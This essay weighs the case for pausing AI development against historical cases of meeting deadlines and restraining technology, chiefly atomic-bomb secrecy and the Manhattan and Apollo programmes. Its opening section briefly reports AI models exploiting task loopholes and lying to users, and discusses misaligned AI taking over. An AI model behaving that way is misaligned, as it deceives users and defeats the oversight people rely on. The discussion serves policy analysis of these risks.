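# Solving hard technical problems on a deadline and halting dangerous technologies: the historical record and the case for pausing AI

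## Two questions about the past and why they matter for AI

The debate over whether to pause the development of artificial intelligence (AI) draws on how often societies have solved hard technical problems by a deadline and how often they have stopped or slowed a technology because of its risks. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic and writes about AI risk in a personal capacity, cites the Allies' mobilisation of 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War as evidence that humanity could make an effort of the size that dangerous AI might demand. But one expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that a slowdown might prove more difficult to agree on than the limits the superpowers placed on their nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

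### Alignment and the proposals for a pause

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers and users intend. It is difficult because of how developers build these systems. As Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, an automated training process sets hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, known as weights, and the model's behaviour emerges from these rather than from lines of code written by engineers. Nobody can edit the weights to give a model a chosen goal the way an engineer can correct a faulty line in an ordinary program. Scher and colleagues also point to failures that developers had tried to prevent, such as models that exploited loopholes in their tasks or lied to users.

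These failures do limited harm while people can still correct the system or switch it off. The larger fear is an irreversible loss of human control over much more capable AI. The economist Li Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that estimates of that danger vary widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in its worked example of development at full speed. Forecasters at Samotsvety gave 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 percent. These groups were not all answering the same question, so an average of their figures would mean little.

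A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary stop to research or use, whether voluntary or legally required. Proposals for AI differ in what they would stop and for how long. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked laboratories to stop training models larger than GPT-4 for six months. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue. In late 2025 the institute gathered signatures for a much broader measure, a prohibition on superintelligence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories would lift the prohibition only after broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.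 Scher and colleagues drafted an international agreement to enforce such a halt, potentially for decades. The proposals of 2026 range from slower development to an outright ban.

Carlsmith calls all of these capability restraint, which means deliberately slowing or stopping gains in what AI systems can do, usually to give safety work more time. A single company can restrain itself, for instance by using its lead over competitors to do safety research, but it gains only as much time as its lead allows, and its competitors carry on. Restraint by many companies needs regulation, and restraint by many countries needs agreement or pressure between governments. Carlsmith considers the international case the hardest, because no world body can regulate states the way a state regulates its companies.

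### How the two questions combine

Can people solve a hard problem in the time available? Can they hold a technology back to gain more time? A society could be very good at one and poor at the other. For example, it might excel at crash programmes, which spend far more money and effort than usual to finish a project sooner, often by trying several approaches at once. That would tell us little about whether it could keep rivals from building something profitable.

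Both answers matter for a pause, which helps only if it holds and if the added time raises the chance of a solution. Let s1 be the chance of solving the problem without the added time, s2 the chance with it, and h the chance that the pause holds. If people try to pause, they end up with s2 when the pause holds and with s1 when it collapses. Their overall chance of success is therefore h × s2 + (1 − h) × s1. Subtracting s1, the chance they had anyway, leaves the benefit of trying:

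gain = h × (s2 − s1), less the costs of pausing

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a pause has a 30 percent chance of holding (h = 0.3) and that the extra time would raise the chance of solving alignment from 40 to 60 percent (s1 = 0.4, s2 = 0.6). The gain before counting the pause's downsides is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so attempting a pause raises the overall chance of success from 40 to 46 percent. A pause certain to hold would add 20 points, but with human survival at stake, six could still be worth a great deal.

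The formula also explains why people who agree about history can disagree about a pause. A strong record of solving problems on time suggests that s1 is already high, which leaves less for a pause to add. If success is 95 percent likely without a pause, a pause can add at most five percentage points, or 1.5 after multiplying by h = 0.3. But the same record may also suggest that researchers use extra time well, which would widen the gap between s1 and s2.

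### What extra time would buy

The gap depends on how productive safety research is, and Gan notes that nobody has measured this in terms of danger removed. Gan's model, built on the AI Futures Project's judgments, sets a ceiling on the monthly danger of catastrophe. In the numerical scenario, the most advanced system would pose about 57 times the permitted danger if researchers learned nothing about safety, so they would have to halve the danger nearly six times. With all of a laboratory's computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task about 17. A laboratory has at most 30 months, made up of 18 for development at full speed and the 12 it can delay before a rival catches up. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no schedule can both stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline.

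The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. For Amodei, the question was always "What would you do with the extra time?" Current models offer far more to study, and Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The two also differ over what a pause would have to achieve politically, since a longer one needs other countries to join.

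The time available may also be shrinking. AI systems increasingly help build more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and Amodei thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. Faster progress lowers s1 unless safety research speeds up to match.

### Whether a pause would hold

Carlsmith thinks the common comparison of the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma may be too gloomy. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does. In Carlsmith's example, by contrast, a country faces a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both hold back. If it expects the rival to rush, it has a reason to rush too. If it expects the rival to wait, rushing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 percent, so waiting can easily be the better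 choice. Here h depends partly on what each government believes about the other, and a government that assumes a pause is hopeless makes one less likely. The reasoning fails if one side does not believe in the danger at all.

A longer pause is also less likely to hold. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. At that rate, a developer outside the agreement with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach the paused frontier in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress might well slow during a pause, and Carlsmith guesses that limits on computing power could hold for at least a few years. Holding for decades looks much more doubtful. A longer pause therefore lowers h, but it also leaves more time for research, which should raise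 s2.

The rules of a pause involve a similar trade-off between h and s2. A complete stop is simpler to define and police, but it may leave alignment researchers without the systems they need to study. If an agreement allows that research, inspectors have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. If it also allows development to resume in stages, each country may have to prove that its next system is safe by revealing sensitive designs that a rival could copy.

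### What a pause costs, and how it can backfire

Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that delay is itself harmful. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, and assumes they would live 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. On those figures, launching at once is better than never launching unless the chance of annihilation exceeds about 97 percent. Waiting for safer methods can still be better than launching at once, but in most of Bostrom's scenarios the best delay is a few years or less. The best delay is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and usually also if progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

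Carlsmith objects that this kind of calculation leaves out future generations, whose existence is also at stake. He also considers waiting less dangerous. He estimates an average person's risk of death at about 0.75 percent a year, where Bostrom uses 2.5 percent, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 percent a year. On these estimates, delay is worthwhile as long as each year reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. In the illustrative example, a five-year pause reduces that risk by twenty points, or four points a year. That is well above the threshold, but the threshold becomes much harder to meet once the easy research is done.

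A pause can also leave the world worse placed to solve the problem, so that s2 falls below s1. This could happen if the rules stop useful safety research too. Bostrom lists other ways it could happen. Work may move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes with weaker oversight. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends and society has no experience with the stages in between. In these cases, a pause that is more likely to hold does more damage. If s2 were 0.35 in the example instead of 0.6, a pause with a 30 percent chance of holding would lose 1.5 percentage points, and one with a 90 percent chance would lose 4.5.

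The formula also assumes that a failed attempt does no harm. Bostrom suggests that it could, because people may ignore later warnings if campaigners call for a pause too early and no disaster follows. With the original numbers, the whole gain disappears if a failed attempt lowers the chance of success from 40 to about 31 percent.

### Judging past efforts and choosing the cases

Three outcomes of past efforts to reduce a risk need separate treatment. An effort may succeed, removing or greatly reducing the harm without unacceptable downsides. Its backers may abandon it because money, political support or technical progress runs out. Or they may carry it through with downsides that may outweigh the harm avoided. For example, a government may fully enforce a ban on a technology but then rely on a more dangerous substitute, which may leave its citizens worse off. Telling these outcomes apart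 requires judging the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the effort or ban. Historians can often establish that a technology stopped, but they usually find it harder to estimate how much harm it would have done.

Eight cases provide the historical evidence. Four mainly concern solving a problem in time: the atomic bomb, the Moon landing, vaccines against Covid-19 and HIV, and the campaigns to eradicate smallpox and malaria. Three mainly concern restraint: the pauses that scientists imposed on genetic engineering, the halting of nuclear power in some countries, and the limits that rival states placed on nuclear tests and biological weapons. These three include both moratoria and a phase-out, which is the planned end of a technology already in use. The eighth case, the ban on industrial chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), belongs to both groups because companies had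 to find substitutes for the chemicals that governments were forbidding. Each case had to be well documented, and the set had to cover different kinds of problems and actors. It also had to include failures, because a list of successes would make any deadline look achievable.

The eight cases were chosen for their records and variety, so they are not a random sample. Well-documented episodes tend to be large and famous, and many projects that ended quietly left few records. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which someone passed up a valuable technology because of harms that would fall mainly on others, has the same problem. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, which favours cases people already remember. The eight cases can show how a deadline was met or how a ban failed, but not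 how often such outcomes occur across a whole class of similar cases. Larger samples of projects and halted technologies are better for estimating those base rates.

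## The atomic bomb: failed secrecy and a crash programme, 1939–1945

The atomic bomb, the first of the eight cases, involved both an attempt at restraint and a race against a deadline. In 1939 a few physicists tried to keep the main facts about nuclear chain reactions from reaching Nazi Germany. They failed that spring and partly succeeded a year later. In 1942 the United States began the Manhattan Project, a crash programme that had two kinds of atomic bomb ready by August 1945.

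### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it, a process called fission. If each split releases enough new neutrons, these split more nuclei, and the reaction can grow into an explosion. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of such a chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that would sustain it. He patented the idea and gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She concluded that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention, according to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015).

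In January 1939 Szilard was in New York, as was Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, gives Fermi's reply to Szilard's request for secrecy as "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely (Szilard remembered a figure of 10 percent) and believed a cautious scientist should play down the possibility, while Szilard believed caution meant preparing for the worst. On 2 February Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning that a cable asking for secrecy might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission research without mentioning secrecy.

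By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that each fission releases about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look just possible. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, then argued for secrecy. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to delay publication. But before Szilard could cable Paris, Joliot-Curie's group announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the important fact, the number of neutrons, was still unpublished.

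Szilard's friends kept recruiting. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, telegraphed the Paris group and cabled Patrick Blackett in Britain, who promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy could work but agreed to try it. A rival group in Washington promised to hold back future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined the plan. Authors would still send papers to journals to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. By early April the plan mainly lacked French agreement.

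### Why the Paris group published

Joliot-Curie's group replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the key result. The Washington physicists had in fact detected only delayed neutrons, which were too few to sustain a chain reaction, and a news service had confused these with the neutrons that fission releases at once. Szilard cabled a correction, but Joliot-Curie answered that he would publish now.

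The group had other reasons, which Weart reconstructed from its members' papers and recollections. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. He and his colleagues hoped to develop nuclear power and feared losing credit and funding if someone else published first. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have carried more weight. They expected copies of private manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. Like Fermi and Bohr, they thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all.

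On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. Weart and Grace blame the publication for starting official research programmes in several countries. The link is less certain for Germany. The historian Mark Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990), traces one of the first German approaches to the government back to a lecture at Göttingen that same month, so the French paper may have been only one of several prompts.

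If the Paris group had not published its results, others might not have been delayed for long. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of hearing about fission. Any competent group with a strong neutron source could then have looked for the neutrons released by fission.

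### Self-censorship in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to impose secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up the chance to build a reputation. The committee did almost nothing. In April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

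Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* in February to hold back his own paper, which argued that a reactor would probably work. He then persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold a thesis on neutron absorption in uranium. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it, and he agreed to delay publication.

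A leak finally changed the system. On 15 June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just joined a National Research Council committee and used that position to ask journal editors to send him all fission papers before printing them. Breit's committee passed the harmless ones and restricted the rest to a small circle of readers. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on the subject. France was collapsing at the time, and leading physicists who would have refused six months earlier now agreed.

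### What the graphite secret was worth

The most disputed secret of 1940 was a measurement of how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on ordinary uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. Graphite, a form of carbon, was far easier to obtain than the main alternative, heavy water, but it works only if it absorbs very few neutrons. Physicists express absorption as a cross section, the effective target area a nucleus presents to a neutron. In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured 3.0 millibarns for carbon, which was low enough for graphite to work as a moderator. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but complied when George Pegram, the head of the physics department, asked too.

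In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg arrived at a neutron absorption cross-section of 7.5 millibarns for carbon and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The German project turned to heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart thought publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war. Ord thinks withholding it probably forced the Germans to depend on heavy water, though he notes that Soviet scientists published accurate values for graphite in 1940 and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

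German records make the secret look much less important. Walker found that another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had shown that Bothe's graphite contained boron and cadmium, which absorb neutrons strongly. Hanle told the German Army, which chose heavy water because making enough pure graphite seemed too expensive. Ord is therefore mistaken that the Germans never discovered the error.

In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) simulated Bothe's experiment with the impurities that Hanle had reported, and the result agreed with Bothe's raw data to within 1 percent. Bothe's graphite was too impure. After correction, its absorption cross-section was 7.7 millibarns, almost exactly the limit of 7.8 that a German theorist had calculated for a working reactor. The figure for the graphite in the first American reactor was 4.1. That graphite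 was made from an unusually pure petroleum coke from a company in Pennsylvania. Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steelmakers needed all the coke they could get.

Fermi's secret figure was close to the modern value of about 3.2 only because of experimental errors, and a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known nuclear physicist, had already predicted 3.0 in 1939. Publishing Fermi's figure might have led Bothe to suspect impurities a few months sooner, but it would not have given him purer graphite. It seems fair to conclude, as Grace does, that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that it fell far behind for other reasons.

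Secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) contrasts Grace's finding of limited or ambiguous success with Ord's greater scepticism, which rests largely on Soviet spying. Soviet physicists had wrongly concluded that a reactor needed enriched uranium, and they corrected the mistake only when spies reported on British and American work in 1943. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, later gave them the details of the plutonium bomb. The secrecy itself also gave Soviet scientists a clue, because they noticed that prominent American physicists had stopped publishing in journals.

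### How the Manhattan Project bought speed

The American programme began slowly. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped to arrange, and Roosevelt set up the uranium committee. The committee's first transfer of funds was $6,000, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, but Lyman Briggs, who chaired the uranium committee, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied, and helped persuade Americans to act. Ord also lists Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science adviser, among those who held up the work. That is too harsh a summary of his role, because in October 1941 Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt and won approval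 to expand the research.

The Army put General Leslie Groves in charge in September 1942, and the project received one of the highest priority ratings. According to Ord's figures, it spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as in the previous three.

Most of the money went on producing fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope, or variant with a particular atomic weight, that a uranium bomb needs. Isotopes of an element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so separating them is extremely laborious. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium, but making plutonium requires large reactors. Nobody knew which method would work in time, so Groves pursued several at once.

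| Route | How it worked | Share of total cost (Ord) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion, Oak Ridge | Uranium gas seeped through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules passed slightly faster | 26% |
| Electromagnetic separation, Oak Ridge | Magnets bent a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones curved more tightly | 24% |
| Thermal diffusion, Oak Ridge | Between a hot and a cold wall, the lighter isotope gathered near the hot one | 1% |
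| Plutonium production, Hanford | Reactors turned uranium-238 into plutonium for chemists to extract | 20% |

The three uranium methods began as alternatives. Late in the war, the engineers realised that each worked best at a different level of enrichment, so they fed the product of one plant into the next. Despite its broad search, the project gave up on the best method, the centrifuge. Small teams got centrifuges working after the war, and they turned out to be about 50 times as efficient.

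A high priority rating helped the project get its reactor graphite in time. In May 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago came within half a percent of a self-sustaining reaction, using a batch of the pure Pennsylvania graphite. They needed about 250 tons more by the end of the year. Until then, as Park and colleagues recount, no graphite order had carried a priority above C. The project could offer the manufacturer an A immediately and an X, the highest rating, the next day. Within a week the government had taken over the company's production capacity. Workers ran the furnaces hotter and for twice as long, and washed their clothes with boron-free soap. The last shipment arrived on 2 December, and the reactor sustained a chain reaction the same day.

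Groves also built factories before scientists had settled how they would work. Construction of the gaseous diffusion plant started in 1943, although nobody had a barrier that was both fine and tough enough. In January 1944 Groves switched to a new type of barrier and had the factory intended for the old type stripped and re-equipped. At Hanford, in Washington State, the chemical company DuPont started building full-scale plutonium reactors when chemists had less than a hundredth of a gram of plutonium to study. The first reactor started up in September 1944 but shut itself down within a day or so, because fission was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. DuPont's engineers had insisted on a large safety margin and built 2,004 fuel channels where the physicists had asked for 1,500. Loading the extra channels with fuel overcame the effect of the xenon.

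The project cost $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. Spending peaked in 1944 at around 0.4 percent of US economic output, and the total equalled roughly nine days of American war spending. Construction took two thirds of the money, and all the scientific work took only 8 percent. The workforce peaked at about 125,000 in June 1944, but so many people left because of the poor conditions that around 500,000 worked on the project at some point. Building a bomb also required physicists. Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets, as Ord notes, but it had driven many of its best physicists abroad, and several were now working for the Allies.

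### The plutonium crisis of 1944

The simplest atomic bomb is a gun that fires one piece of fissile material down a barrel into another. Neither piece can sustain an explosive chain reaction alone, but the two together can. The pieces have to come fully together before a stray neutron starts the reaction. If the reaction starts early, the material heats up and blows itself apart after releasing only a small part of its energy, which physicists call a fizzle.

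Uranium-235 emits few stray neutrons, so a gun works well. Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, planned a faster gun for plutonium, about 17 feet long and designed to fire at some 3,000 feet per second. Its designers relied on tests of tiny plutonium samples made in cyclotrons, machines that speed up particles and fire them at a target.

In April 1944 the first plutonium from a reactor reached Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè's group measured its rate of spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without a neutron striking it, and found it about five times as high as in the cyclotron samples. The rate was higher because a reactor exposes uranium to far more neutrons than a cyclotron does, so some of the new plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously much more often. Plutonium from Hanford would spend longer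 in the reactor and contain even more plutonium-240.

By July further measurements had left no doubt that no practical gun could bring the pieces together fast enough. Separating the two plutonium isotopes would have been harder than separating the uranium isotopes, because their masses differ by one unit rather than three. It would also have needed another enormous plant. Giving up plutonium would have made the nearly finished reactors at Hanford useless for the war. On 17 July the project's leaders abandoned the plutonium gun.

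The remaining option was implosion. Explosives around a ball of plutonium would squeeze it inwards from every side, raising its density until a chain reaction could start. Implosion is much faster than firing a gun. Seth Neddermeyer had proposed the idea in 1943 and been testing it with a small group. That autumn the mathematician John von Neumann showed how more powerful charges could improve it. The difficulty was making the blast symmetrical, since even slight unevenness would squirt the metal out sideways.

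In August Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion. One division, under Robert Bacher, worked on the physics of the device, and another, under the chemist George Kistiakowsky, developed the explosives, while a smaller team finished the uranium gun. Kistiakowsky's division made explosive lenses, which combine fast and slow explosives so that the shock wave reaches every part of the plutonium ball at the same moment. Other groups developed several ways of observing test implosions, in case some of the methods failed. The laboratory adopted the physicist Robert Christy's suggestion of a nearly solid core instead of a hollow one, which used plutonium less efficiently but tolerated an uneven blast better. On 16 July 1945, a day short of a year after the laboratory dropped the plutonium gun, the implosion device exploded in the New Mexico desert with the force of about 21,000 tons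 of TNT.

Ord doubts that implosion would have worked in time without von Neumann, Kistiakowsky and Teller. The case for Teller is the weakest, because he helped develop the early theory but declined to do the detailed calculations in 1944, so Oppenheimer gave that work to Rudolf Peierls. Ord also suggests that if the project's leaders had foreseen the plutonium-240 problem at the start, they might never have built Hanford, and would then have had no plutonium when implosion succeeded.

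### The calculation about igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer's group was already discussing a much stronger bomb powered by fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Teller noticed that the unprecedented heat of an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough heat to fuse more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere burned. The hydrogen in the oceans might fuse in a similar way. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the risk, and Compton later wrote that accepting Nazi rule would have been better than taking it. The group soon decided that the apparent danger came from Teller's very pessimistic assumptions, and work continued.

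Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out a fuller calculation in a Los Alamos report of 1946. They compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen would heat the air with the rate at which hot electrons would lose energy as escaping radiation. The reaction could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen nuclei react far more readily than anyone expected, and the loss still exceeded the gain at every temperature. But the margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at roughly 100 billion degrees the loss was only about 1.6 times the gain. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and another process would have cooled the air anyway. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

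Ord considers the original check inadequate because secrecy prevented outside review and the people doing it wanted the bomb to go ahead. His main evidence is Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. The designers expected about 5 megatons and got 15, more than a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of two lithium isotopes in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons broke it up and produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

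At Castle Bravo, excellent physicists with more time and better data overlooked an important reaction. Their prediction of 5 megatons was a best estimate, which an overlooked reaction can easily throw off. But the 1946 calculation was a worst case that already assumed nitrogen to be extremely reactive, so its conclusion could hold despite a similar error. Ord's criticism applies better to 1942, when a few people settled the matter quickly and in private. He proposes that a second team should have checked the result independently and that another should have argued for stopping.

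### Why Rotblat left

Many of the scientists joined because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944, was one of them. He believed that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using such a weapon.

By then the German project posed little danger. According to Walker, the German Army had decided by early 1942 not to expand it to industrial scale, because a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. That was months before Groves took over the American project. Hans Bethe goes further in *The German Uranium Project* (2000), arguing that Heisenberg was not working on a bomb at all, since in 1945 he still did not know how to calculate how much material one needs. The Allies did not know in 1942 that they were ahead, and Ord finds it puzzling that they made so little effort to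 find out. Groves created an intelligence unit for this purpose only in the autumn of 1943, according to The New York Review of Books. In November 1944 the unit searched German physicists' papers in Strasbourg and found strong evidence that Germany had no bomb.

Rotblat asked to leave as soon as he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he left on Christmas Eve 1944. In a 1985 essay he recalled another reason. At a dinner in March 1944, Groves had said that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. The story rests on Rotblat's memory of a conversation four decades earlier, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the start. Security officers suspected Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviets, and he had to agree not to tell colleagues why he was leaving.

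Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience. Some colleagues who shared his doubts told him they were staying to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers. Roosevelt and Churchill had already agreed in September 1944 that they might use it against Japan. About half of the project's spending fell in 1944, so by the time Rotblat left, most of the money had been spent and a working bomb was months away. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test. Szilard stayed on and petitioned the government that July to give Japan a chance to surrender before using the bomb, but the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build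 a bomb.

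## The Moon landing: a deadline met after a fatal fire

Project Apollo landed two American astronauts on the Moon on 20 July 1969, five months before the deadline that President John F. Kennedy had set in 1961. Like the Manhattan Project, it was a crash programme, but it was public and took place in peacetime. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a test. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) then flew no astronauts for about 21 months while it redesigned the spacecraft, and still met the deadline.

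### What NASA knew in May 1961

On 25 May 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely "before this decade is out". By then Americans had spent 15 minutes and 22 seconds in space and the Soviets 108 minutes, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's history of the spacecraft. Smithsonian Magazine's *What You Didn't Know About Apollo 11 Mission* points out that NASA had no rocket that could take astronauts to the Moon, no computer small enough to guide them and no suits for the journey. Doctors feared people might not think clearly in weightlessness, and mathematicians doubted they could calculate how to bring two spacecraft together in orbit.

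NASA was better prepared than this suggests. Its planners had made a lunar landing their goal in mid-1959, as Logsdon shows in *Planning for a Lunar Journey*, and engineers were already developing the large F-1 rocket engine. In February 1961 a group under George Low estimated that a landing was possible between 1968 and 1971 for about $7 billion. Robert Seamans, NASA's general manager at the time, later wrote in *Project Apollo* that this figure left out a great deal. Two months before the group's estimate, President Eisenhower's science adviser had reported estimates of $26 to $38 billion, much closer to the final cost.

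The draft of Kennedy's speech promised a landing in 1967, the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution, when many Americans expected a Soviet attempt. NASA's administrator, James Webb, asked for a less exact promise. The change gave the agency two more years to deal with unexpected problems, according to American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position*.

Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. Including the Gemini flights and robotic probes that prepared for it, the total was $28 billion, or $338 billion in 2025 dollars. Even allowing for different price years, that is several times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, because most of the money went on development. The Planetary Society considers this early funding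 one reason the programme kept to its schedule.

### Choices that saved time

NASA first had to choose how to reach the Moon. A giant rocket called Nova could have sent a complete spacecraft to land there and fly home, but Low's group thought developing it would add one or two years. The alternative was rendezvous, in which spacecraft meet and join in orbit. Many planners wanted to do this in orbit around the Earth, using several launches of smaller rockets to assemble or refuel the craft. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, argued for doing it in orbit around the Moon.

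In Houbolt's plan, the main spacecraft stays in lunar orbit while a small lander carries astronauts down and back up. The heat shield and the fuel for the journey home stay in orbit too, so the lander needs far less fuel to land and take off again. In June 1961 a NASA committee calculated that this might halve the weight sent towards the Moon, so that one rocket could replace two or three. But a crew that failed to rejoin the main spacecraft could not get home, and ground stations could offer little help at that distance. The committee strongly preferred a rendezvous in Earth orbit. NASA switched to Houbolt's plan in July 1962, and the lighter load allowed a single Saturn V rocket to launch the whole mission.

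The Saturn V then threatened the schedule. In September 1963 George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, asked two experienced engineers for an independent assessment. They told him the first landing might be possible in late 1971, according to *What If Apollo Astronauts Could Not Ride the Saturn V Rocket?* (2015). The existing plan was to test the rocket one stage at a time, with dummy stages on top. A month later, in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (1963), Mueller ordered "all-up" testing, in which even the first flight would use every stage and a real spacecraft.

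Wernher von Braun's rocket engineers objected to all-up testing, but the dummy stages used in their own method would have changed how the rocket flew. Water is much denser than liquid hydrogen, so a dummy stage filled with water would be shorter than the real one. Filling the dummy with liquid hydrogen would solve that, but then they might as well fly a working stage. Von Braun later concluded in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that a 1969 landing would have been impossible without all-up testing, since the old approach needed at least ten uncrewed Saturn V flights.

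NASA flew the Saturn V only twice without a crew before putting astronauts on the third flight. The first test, in November 1967, went very well. On the second, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently, two engines shut down early and another failed to restart. Engineers found the causes in ground tests, and NASA did not repeat the flight. *Stages to Saturn*, NASA's history of the Saturn rockets, counts no failures in 32 launches, which is lenient given the problems on the second test.

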